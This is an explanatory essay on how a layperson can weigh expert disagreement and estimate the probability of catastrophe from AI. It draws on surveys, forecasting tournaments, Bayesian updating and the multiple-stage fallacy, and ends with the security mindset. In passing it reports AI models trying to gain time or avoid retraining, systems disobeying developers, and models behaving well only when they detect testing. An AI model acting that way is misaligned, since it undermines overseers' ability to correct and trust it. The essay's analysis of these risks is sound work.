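AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is this large, based on the 2023 round, in which 15% replied. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. The most convincing evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People with little interest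 in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to push the number up.

This check cannot account for researchers who ignored the invitation because they find such surveys silly. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined the invitation for their reasons. Only twelve gave any, and two of them cited consequences they expected from this sort of research. Other biases may work in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks the newer sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

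Inconsistent answers are probably a more serious problem than non-response bias. In the newer round, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098, which is 56 years later for what sounds like nearly the same achievement. Probabilities of extinction can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would write 0% or 1%, which doesn't explain a median of 5%. That is a good reply, but it does not establish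 that 5% is a considered judgement.

Other surveys appear to contradict AI Impacts mainly because their questions were different. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Over 4,000 answered, and only 3% named existential risk. A person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something they expect to happen next year. Among AI Impacts' own respondents, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals.

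By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, such as Hurricane Katrina caused. This is a far lower bar than extinction or permanent loss of control, so the teacher should not compare the two results directly.

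Smaller polls show a similar spread of opinion. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Among 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk before 2050 at 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called it low, and a third group said too little is known to estimate it. A survey that allows only numerical answers will tend to miss that third group.

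### Forecasters

AI researchers know about AI, but most of them have no particular practice in estimating probabilities. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with people who do. The 169 participants included experts on several global dangers and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments on short-term political and economic questions. Participants exchanged arguments for months, with rewards for good explanations.

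In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Across both superforecasters and domain experts, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's result as near 3%, omitting the superforecasters' estimate.

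The institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and scores their forecasts as outcomes become known. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg columnist, whose piece Insider.gr carries in Greek, calls the panel the best attempt to forecast AI that they know of. The columnist thinks AI probably won't kill us all, but still finds the odds worrying. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

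The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also asks its expert panel about harms short of mass death. The experts give roughly a 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. An advantage of asking about such harms rather than extinction is that people will be able to check the forecasts.

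### Credentials, and expertise in what?

Credentials do little to settle the dispute, because experts with the same credentials disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March that models which could evade human control are "on the horizon". LeCun thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. He told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will decide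 what information people see.

Other specialists are similarly divided. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because institutions are slow to adopt new tools. They think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means.

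A prize for deep learning shows that its winner understands how to build deep-learning systems. The argument for catastrophe also depends on claims about how a system much more capable than any existing one would behave, and about what companies and governments would do. No group is clearly the expert on those claims. Machine-learning researchers know how training works. Safety researchers have spent the longest studying how it could go wrong, though many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Forecasters have practice in weighing mixed evidence, but mostly on questions with many precedents. Security engineers know how defences fail when someone attacks them, but they may know little about AI.

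In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined how much experts know outside their own specialism by surveying 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

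The least concerned respondents also knew the least about the ideas of AI safety. Among experts familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. Of all the experts, 63% had either never come across the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

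Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the safety literature. If he is right, the teacher should give less weight to sceptics who haven't read it. But scepticism could also be why they haven't read it, since people who find the danger far-fetched have less reason to keep reading about it. Similarly, churchgoers probably know more theology than atheists, but few atheists would accept that as a reason to believe in God.

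Some details of the survey make me doubt the first reading, or at least a strong version of it. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was -0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. About one in ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship that also paid for the study, and their answers alone would tend to produce such a correlation. Field also gave each participant one of four short articles at random and found no clear effect on their opinions. A five-minute excerpt is a weak test, but the sceptics also hardly changed their views in a better one, an eight-week exchange with worried experts.

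The most concerned respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar than the rest with the methods of machine learning. So each camp can cite the survey as some evidence that the other doesn't know the relevant subject.

### What each side stands to gain

An expert's interests matter when they would lead her to say the same thing whether or not it was true. They push the likelihood ratio of her testimony towards 1, making it weaker evidence. She may still be right, and the person with something to gain may also know the most.

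AI companies have reasons both to stress the danger of AI and to play it down. A company that warns of superintelligence advertises the power of its product, and critics cited by TVW say that talk of doom could lead to rules that favour large firms over small competitors. But the same company loses money if governments restrict what it can sell. Since its interests could explain either a warning or a reassurance, its public statements are weak evidence about the risk.

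Employees' statements are a little more informative. In July 2026, 1,171 people at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, say that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. Slower progress could cost them money, but a rule that bound every company would protect those already in the lead, so the signatories were not clearly speaking against their own interests.

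Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is better evidence of sincerity, since he gave up a job to say that his former colleagues believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, according to International Business Times. Hinton also left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. These departures make it harder to dismiss the warnings as only a sales technique, but they don't show that the warnings are right, since people often make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

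Safety organisations need donors to believe the danger is real. AI Impacts has used the name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, alongside other affiliations, on some survey invitations. It answers the charge of pleasing funders by saying that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This seems a fair answer about money, but it does less to address the worry that researchers who already believe in a danger will ask about it in ways that make it look larger. AI Impacts has limited the room for that by keeping its questions almost unchanged since 2016.

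Sceptics have interests too. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which would be subject to any strict rules on AI models, and he has since founded a company that is developing an alternative to the language models his opponents worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor made their names by exposing exaggerated claims about AI. The University College London team works on responsible innovation, a field that would gain if attention moved from extinction to present harms. Governments are not neutral either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sees slowing down as a threat in itself, because it expects China would not slow down.

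Since interests are spread this evenly, the teacher cannot use them to dismiss one side, but she can use them to decide which statements deserve more weight. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more, such as when a safety researcher says that a popular argument for doom fails, or a company reports an embarrassing failure of its own system.

### Who has been right before?

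Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. For example, a novice who can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens when predicted.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined Yudkowsky's track record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought that many people in the effective altruism movement were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk, and that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best. Besides the failed prediction about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky had once thought his own small team had a substantial chance of building a transformative AI system by about 2010. In 2008 he had argued that a small project might leap ahead of the rest of the world through a few insights,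 without much computing power. Since then, progress has come in many steps and has required vast amounts of computing power.

Critics replied that Garfinkel had collected misses and left out hits, especially that Yudkowsky took AI seriously long before most of the field. They also thought it unfair to count forecasts Yudkowsky made at about twenty and later disowned. Garfinkel had been open about choosing negative examples, which he thought his readers knew less well than the successes. I think the post shows that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's figure on his authority alone. But we can't tell from a list of misses whether he is better or worse than other experts without knowing how they did on the same questions.

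Experts on AI risk have occasionally made forecasts that can now be checked. By early 2022, Christiano had given an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts gave this about 9% and superforecasters about 2%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had done it in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability Christiano did, which is a likelihood ratio of at least 2 in his favour. The result is therefore modest evidence for Yudkowsky over Christiano, and somewhat stronger evidence for the experts over the superforecasters, at least about the speed of AI progress in mathematics.

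Famous researchers have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals were still hiring them long after that. In early 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text, however large, would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering that question correctly within about a year. AI researchers as a group have repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. According to Portfolio, the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the newest one.

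These misses suggest that the teacher should be wary of anyone who is very confident that some capability is far off, and should allow for experts and superforecasters having underestimated the pace of progress. Progress in AI bears mainly on the third premise of the argument for catastrophic risk, that AI systems will be highly capable. Someone who gave each of the four premises 70% had a credence of about 24% in all four. If good forecasts about capabilities persuade her to raise the third premise to 90%, the total rises to about 31%. Rapid progress might also raise the second premise a little, by leaving less time to solve alignment. But a forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about whether it will have bad goals or whether people could stop it. Christiano is alarmed about AI risk even though he expected slower progress in mathematics than Yudkowsky did.

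Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score, because nobody would be alive to confirm a correct one. Survival counts as evidence, but how much depends on what people predicted. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates from current and former employees of AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

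If three years pass without either and humanity is still here, Williams will have given that outcome a 30% chance. Someone who put the risk at 10% over the same period will have given it 90%, a likelihood ratio of 3 against Williams. Someone who put the risk at 1% will have given it 99%, a ratio of only 1.1 compared with the person who said 10%. Waiting can therefore discredit the most extreme short-term forecasts fairly quickly, but the teacher will learn almost nothing from it about whether to believe the experts who say 1% or those who say 10%.

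## How can a layperson turn this evidence into a probability?

One way is to break the case for catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog does this in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the review Harms was answering when he defended Yudkowsky and Soares. He lists five things that could stop misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and estimates the chance that each would work if the ones before it had failed.

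| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to be enough for alignment | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers solve alignment with better methods | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| Even a superintelligent AI cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

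Multiplying the last column gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. The reviewer calls himself "a rosy optimist" compared with others who have looked into the subject. He still thinks a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill his readers than a car accident, and he urges many of them to take jobs in alignment research.

A layperson can use the table to see which of his guesses matter most. He originally gave the last step 70%, and raised it to 80% when he learned that a finished AI model might run on a personal computer instead of in a data centre. This raised the total only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The three middle steps matter much more. If we raise each of those factors by 0.2, the total becomes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 11%. If we lower each by 0.2, it becomes 0.14%. Hardly anyone could say whether researchers have a 70% or a 50% chance of solving alignment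 in time, but being off by that much on all three steps can change the total from about one in 700 to one in nine.

A commenter on the review argues that the errors are probably correlated, since a person who is too optimistic about one step is likely to be too optimistic about the rest. They may therefore not cancel out. Correlation changes the best single estimate as well as the spread. Suppose the three middle factors are equally likely to be all 0.2 too low or all 0.2 too high. The overall probability is then either 10.8% or 0.14%, and the average is about 5.5%, more than twice the original 2.6%. If the errors were independent, the average would stay at 2.6%.

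### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises against this style of reasoning. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles Donald Trump would have to clear to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each and put his overall chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

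Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes. One is failing to update on the earlier stages. They should estimate each stage's probability as if they had seen all the previous stages happen, which would have taught them a lot. A candidate who has survived months of attacks is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also describes Silver's error as a failure to allow for dependence between the hurdles. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule don't update far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing it.

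Another mistake is to ignore other routes to the same outcome, which makes a stage look necessary when it isn't. People also tend to choose middling probabilities. Someone who avoids going above 90% will give a sequence of twenty stages at most a 12% chance, however likely each stage is.

Harms accuses the reviewer of all three. His best evidence concerns the two alignment steps. If ordinary training has failed to align an AI system, alignment is probably harder than people had hoped, and the better methods are more likely to fail too. Yet the reviewer is optimistic about the better methods partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, in which they reward the behaviour they want, even though he had already assumed in the previous step that this didn't work.

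Suppose, for example, that there is a two in three chance that alignment is an easy problem. Ordinary training and the better methods each have a 95% chance of solving it if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Considered alone, either approach has a 70% chance of success, as in the table. But if ordinary training fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises from one in three to eight in nine, and the better methods' chance of success falls to 28%. Replacing 70% with 28% in the reviewer's third step raises his total from 2.6% to 6.2%.

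Harms also mentions other routes, including people who deliberately use AI to commit an atrocity, a single rogue system in a world of mostly aligned ones, and a gradual loss of influence as humans fail to keep up. The reviewer did account for deliberate misuse. His 2.6% covers only misalignment, and he separately gives about 8% to AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. His estimate of the total risk from AI is therefore around 10%, and quoting only the 2.6% makes him sound less worried than he is.

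Harms illustrates the third mistake by reversing the method. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity must survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for 100 years. He imagines knowing nothing in particular about 2093 and deciding that a 99% chance of surviving that year feels reasonable. If he does this for every year, the chance of surviving the century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, which means a 63% chance of doom. The 99% is a poor estimate because it ignores that, to reach 2093, humanity must already have lived with superintelligence for 67 years. In that world, the risk in any one year might be far below 1%.

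The reviewer had anticipated this criticism. In a passage Harms quotes, he says he explicitly assumes that the earlier stages have failed when he judges each later one. He adds that people also make the opposite error, finding a long story convincing and forgetting to multiply the probabilities at all. Another of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman similarly replied that he had used conditional probabilities, and he wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

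These replies are right that multiplying conditional probabilities is not itself a fallacy, since the rule is a theorem. But someone can call a number conditional without working out what the condition implies, and the reviewer's repeated use of the same reason suggests that this happened at least once.

Harms also uses the method himself when it helps his side. To dispute the 60% chance that a near miss would save humanity, he lists five things that would have to go right: the AI would have to be scary, and people would have to notice, band together against it, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80% each, that comes to about 33%, which would raise the reviewer's total to 4.4%. Splitting an outcome into required steps can therefore make it look unlikely, whether the outcome is catastrophe or rescue. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*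 describes a related way to inflate a probability, by listing many alternative routes to an event and slightly overestimating each. A worried person can usually think of more routes, and ten independent ones at 5% each already give about a 40% chance that at least one occurs.

The teacher can check her estimate by calculating the probability of both outcomes. If she multiplies probabilities and gets a 3% chance of catastrophe, she should also list what a good outcome requires and multiply those probabilities. If she gets 20%, the two add up to only 23%, so some of her numbers must be wrong. She can also try the shorter version that Harms recommends, which has only two questions: whether anyone will build superintelligent AI, and whether things will be fine if they do. The reviewer's figures imply a 97% chance that misalignment doesn't cause a catastrophe even if someone builds it. If the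 teacher's answer to that question is nearer 80%, she should look for the step that explains the difference before trusting either result.

### When experts share a source

A layperson gets most of the numbers for such a calculation from other people, so she needs a way to combine what they tell her. Suppose the teacher starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and hears warnings from three experts. Each expert would give such a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the experts reached their views independently, she can multiply the three ratios, and her odds become 27 to 19, or about 59%. If all three are repeating the same report, she can count only one ratio, and her odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%.

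Real experts usually fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Suppose the second and third each had an even chance of repeating the first, and would otherwise have judged for themselves. Each would then have warned her 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if not, so their ratios fall from 3 to about 1.3. All three warnings together take her to about 22%, so a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of the value of the second and third warnings.

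An expert who contradicts the first clearly hasn't copied him, so the disagreement counts in full. If the third expert had declined to warn her, the ratio would have been one half whether or not she suspected copying. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance, so three sceptics who repeat one essay about why AI cannot have goals should count as one.

She can make a similar mistake with her starting point. If she chose 5% because it was the median answer in a survey of AI researchers, her credence already accounts for their opinions. She shouldn't raise it when three of those researchers appear on the radio, unless they report something the survey answers didn't reflect, such as a new experiment.

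### The chance that the argument is mistaken

A calculation can also be wrong as a whole. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss this in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about risks with low probabilities and high stakes, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If an argument gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument contains an error may be much larger than the probability it gives. An overall credence has to include both possibilities:

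credence = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the risk from AI is one in a million. He is 95% sure of the argument, and without it he would put the risk at 5%. His overall estimate should then be almost exactly 0.25%, which is the 5% chance that his argument is wrong multiplied by the 5% risk he would assign in that case. That is 2,500 times the figure he argued for. To hold an estimate near one in a million, he would need to be almost certain of his reasoning, which is hard to justify on a subject where able people disagree.

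The formula also limits how confident pessimists can be. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of an existential catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, though he says Yudkowsky doesn't endorse that number and opposes giving specific ones. Someone might hold that view because of an argument that, if sound, makes catastrophe certain, and might say 10% without it. To reach 99%, he must be about 99% sure that the argument is sound. If he is only 80% sure, his credence should be 82%, which is still very high but leaves an 18% chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of 1%.

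Doubting an argument moves a person back towards the probability they would give without it, not necessarily towards 50%. That probability might be well below 1% for someone who thinks catastrophes of this kind are very rare. The teacher should give the book's argument a larger chance of being flawed than Yudkowsky does, and so end up closer to where she began.

### Do these numbers mean anything?

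In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a forecaster should allow for mistakes in his own model, but they argue that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. The teacher's estimate of the chance of a flaw, whether 20%, 5% or 1%, is therefore a guess, and so is any credence that depends on it.

They also find no firmer basis for such a number. People have compared an AI catastrophe with past events such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The closest attempts at a theory rest on the assumption that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that is correct, it helps predict when such a machine might arrive,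 not what it would do.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for their widely differing answers. They found much the same speculation that anyone might produce in conversation, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Averaging such forecasts won't help if the forecasters share a bias, just as three experts who rely on one source count as one. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect they do, because people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up this kind of forecasting.

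Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode whose host takes AI risk seriously, dismisses the essay for misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. But Narayanan and Kapoor ask why anyone should adopt someone else's credence about a unique event. Bayesian reasoning does allow people to hold such credences, and they don't deny that.

A better reply is that the unreliability counts equally against very low figures, and a government has to act as though the risk has some size. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that avoiding the catastrophe is worth $1 trillion (far too little for human extinction, but it keeps the sums simple). The precaution is worth its cost if the catastrophe is more than 1% likely. An official who rejects it because the probability is unknowable makes the same choice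 as one who is sure the probability is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about limiting people's freedom may still justify his decision, but someone who accepts that principle may still need her own probability to decide how to vote or where to give money.

The teacher can give her probability as a range. Having seen how far the five-stage estimate moves, she might say that the risk is between 1% and 15%, and that she would use 5% if she had to choose one figure. She can find the low end by making all her doubtful guesses more optimistic at once, and the high end by making them all more pessimistic. The range reflects how little she knows, but she can still use it to make some decisions. She can support a precaution that is worth taking at any risk above 1%, but if it is only worth taking above 8%, she should admit that she doesn't know whether to support it. A range of 0.1% to 90%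 would be hard to criticise, but it would help with hardly any decision.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, goes further and presents a whole distribution of risk estimates. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, but he preferred to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

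For decisions, though, the average usually matters more than the most likely value. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone whose estimate is 1%, but who comes to see a 90% chance that this is right, an 8% chance that the true figure is zero and a 2% chance that it is 30%. Her overall estimate should rise to 1.5%, even though she thinks zero is four times as likely as 30%. A low estimate can rise much further than it can fall, so taking a pessimist slightly seriously changes it more than taking an optimist seriously.

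### Expecting to become more worried

Suppose the teacher settles on 5%, but suspects that she will be at 20% in a few years, once AI systems are much more capable. She has made a mistake, because her credence should already reflect the evidence she expects. In probability theory, the precise version of this rule is that a person's present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Yudkowsky named this conservation of expected evidence. If she gives a 20% chance to news that would raise her credence from 5% to 15%, then she must lower it to 2.5% if the news doesn't come, since 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%.

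Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies the rule in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that each time a company released an impressive model such as GPT-4, many people became much more worried, although they could have predicted that AI would keep improving. The rule limits how likely a consistent person can think such increases in her own worry are. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If she thought she had a 60% chance of reaching 2%, her average future credence would be at least 1.2%, so her current credence should be at least 1.2% too.

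Carlsmith thinks the usual cause is that people's feelings lag behind their beliefs. A friend once told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. Months later, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party, and he began to take more seriously the idea that we live in a simulation ourselves. But he had been nearly certain that he would see something like this, so the paper should hardly have affected him. Someone who says that AI will be extraordinarily powerful by 2035 but feels no concern about it could ask herself how she expects to feel when she is using it.

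A person can sometimes predict that she will become more worried without being inconsistent. Suppose the teacher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will surpass humans by 2045, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. Her credence in catastrophe today is 4%. It will probably rise to 5% when the technology arrives, before she finds out whether it is safe, but that is an increase of only one percentage point. If the technology doesn't arrive by then, her credence will fall to zero. In general, Carlsmith says, people should expect evidence to move them towards the truth, so a sceptic who is right should usually become less worried over the years. One who keeps becoming more worried should take that as a sign that her earlier credences were too low. He adds that a person who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should say "oops" rather than defend the old number for the sake of consistency.

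The rule covers only changes of mind that evidence would justify. If the teacher expects a second alarming book to frighten her whether or not its argument is sound, she has no reason to be more frightened now. She should plan to discount the second book when she reads it.

### Deciding in advance what would count

People who don't decide beforehand what would count as evidence can find confirmation in almost anything. They can take an AI system's misbehaviour as proof that it is dangerous and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. But if misbehaviour raises the probability that the system is dangerous, good behaviour must lower it, though perhaps only very slightly if the system can tell when people are testing it.

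The reviewer and Harms disagree about a case like this. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reviewer argues that if current training produced catastrophically misaligned systems, we should already have seen models seriously considering a takeover in this reasoning, and we have not. Harms replies that he wouldn't expect to see this yet even if the models were misaligned, because thoughts of takeover earn no reward in training and current models have little strategic sense. He would expect smaller signs, such as a model trying to gain more time or avoid retraining, and says researchers have seen those.

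They disagree about how likely a misaligned model is to show no thoughts of takeover. Suppose a safe model would certainly show none. If a misaligned model would show none half the time, then seeing none has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and should lower a 5% credence in misalignment to 2.6%. If a misaligned model would show none 90% of the time, the credence should fall only to 4.5%. Choosing these numbers before looking at the evidence makes it harder to adjust them afterwards to suit the answer.

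The teacher could list a few things that might happen by the end of 2028 and write beside each how likely it would be if a catastrophe were coming and how likely if not. The figures below are illustrative and assume that she starts at 5%.

| Possible observation by the end of 2028 | Chance if catastrophe is coming | Chance if not | Credence if it happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
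| The most capable systems still disobey their developers after repeated training to stop it | 60% | 30% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Independent teams can reliably predict a model's misbehaviour by examining its inner workings | 10% | 30% | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Leading companies accept a slowdown that outsiders can verify | 20% | 30% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| New models beat old ones on standard tests | 99% | 99% | 5% | 5% |

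The table includes the last row because progress on tests is the news she will see most often. She already expects it, so it shouldn't change her credence. For the other rows, she should lower her credence if the bad news doesn't arrive, which worried people easily forget, and raise it if the good news doesn't arrive, which sceptics easily forget. She shouldn't multiply all the rows together, because they may not be independent. For example, companies that learn to predict misbehaviour may also find it easier to train it away.

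If she makes enough forecasts from a list like this, she can check later whether she is calibrated about AI news. But she can't use her score on these questions to check whether 5% was the right credence in a catastrophe, which can happen only once. Scoring can also distort the estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the high end of his range.

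Researchers have tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. This worked about as well as ordinary scoring for questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies, where effort and evidence could bring people closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth about AI catastrophe. The 2022 tournament published its medians, so a forecaster who wants the reward may do best by repeating them.

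## What is the security mindset?

Some of the evidence on the teacher's list will come from tests that AI systems pass or fail. How strongly a passed test counts as evidence depends on what could make the system fail later. People who work in computer security call their way of thinking about this the security mindset.

The standard description is Bruce Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*. Schneier, a cryptographer, remembers opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card for the buyer to write an address on so that the company could mail some. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote down. He had a similar reaction to SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables as proof of ownership. He thought it would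 be a better idea to paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables and call the police.

Bruce Schneier writes that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how someone could make them fail. In his example, a student collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name. She wondered whether a thief who knew a customer's name could do the same, whereas most customers would have been pleased with the convenience.

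Several readers of the essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One mentioned an engineer who joins two expensive castings with a bolt that will break before they do. Another reader replied that engineers mostly study accidental failures, such as flood or lightning damage, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent person causes on purpose. He added that accidents are often so much more likely than attacks that listening to the engineer makes more sense.

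### Failures that look harmless

An unexpected tube of ants does nobody much harm. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to Schneier on the blog Freedom to Tinker, argues that security professionals dislike such oddities anyway, because a clever attacker can combine several of them into something dangerous. (CITP is Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.)

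For example, companies that didn't want replies to their emails often sent them from donotreply@donotreply.com, although they did not own that domain. Then someone registered it and began to receive everything sent there, including notices of failed delivery. Some of these contained the original email, so he ended up with strangers' bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

The companies could have protected themselves by refusing to use an address they didn't control, even if they saw no harm in it. They could also have thought hard about what mail might go there and realised that some of it was sensitive, but that works only for people clever enough to foresee the trouble. Refusing would also have been easy because, as one commenter hinted, an internet standard already reserved some domain names that nobody can register.

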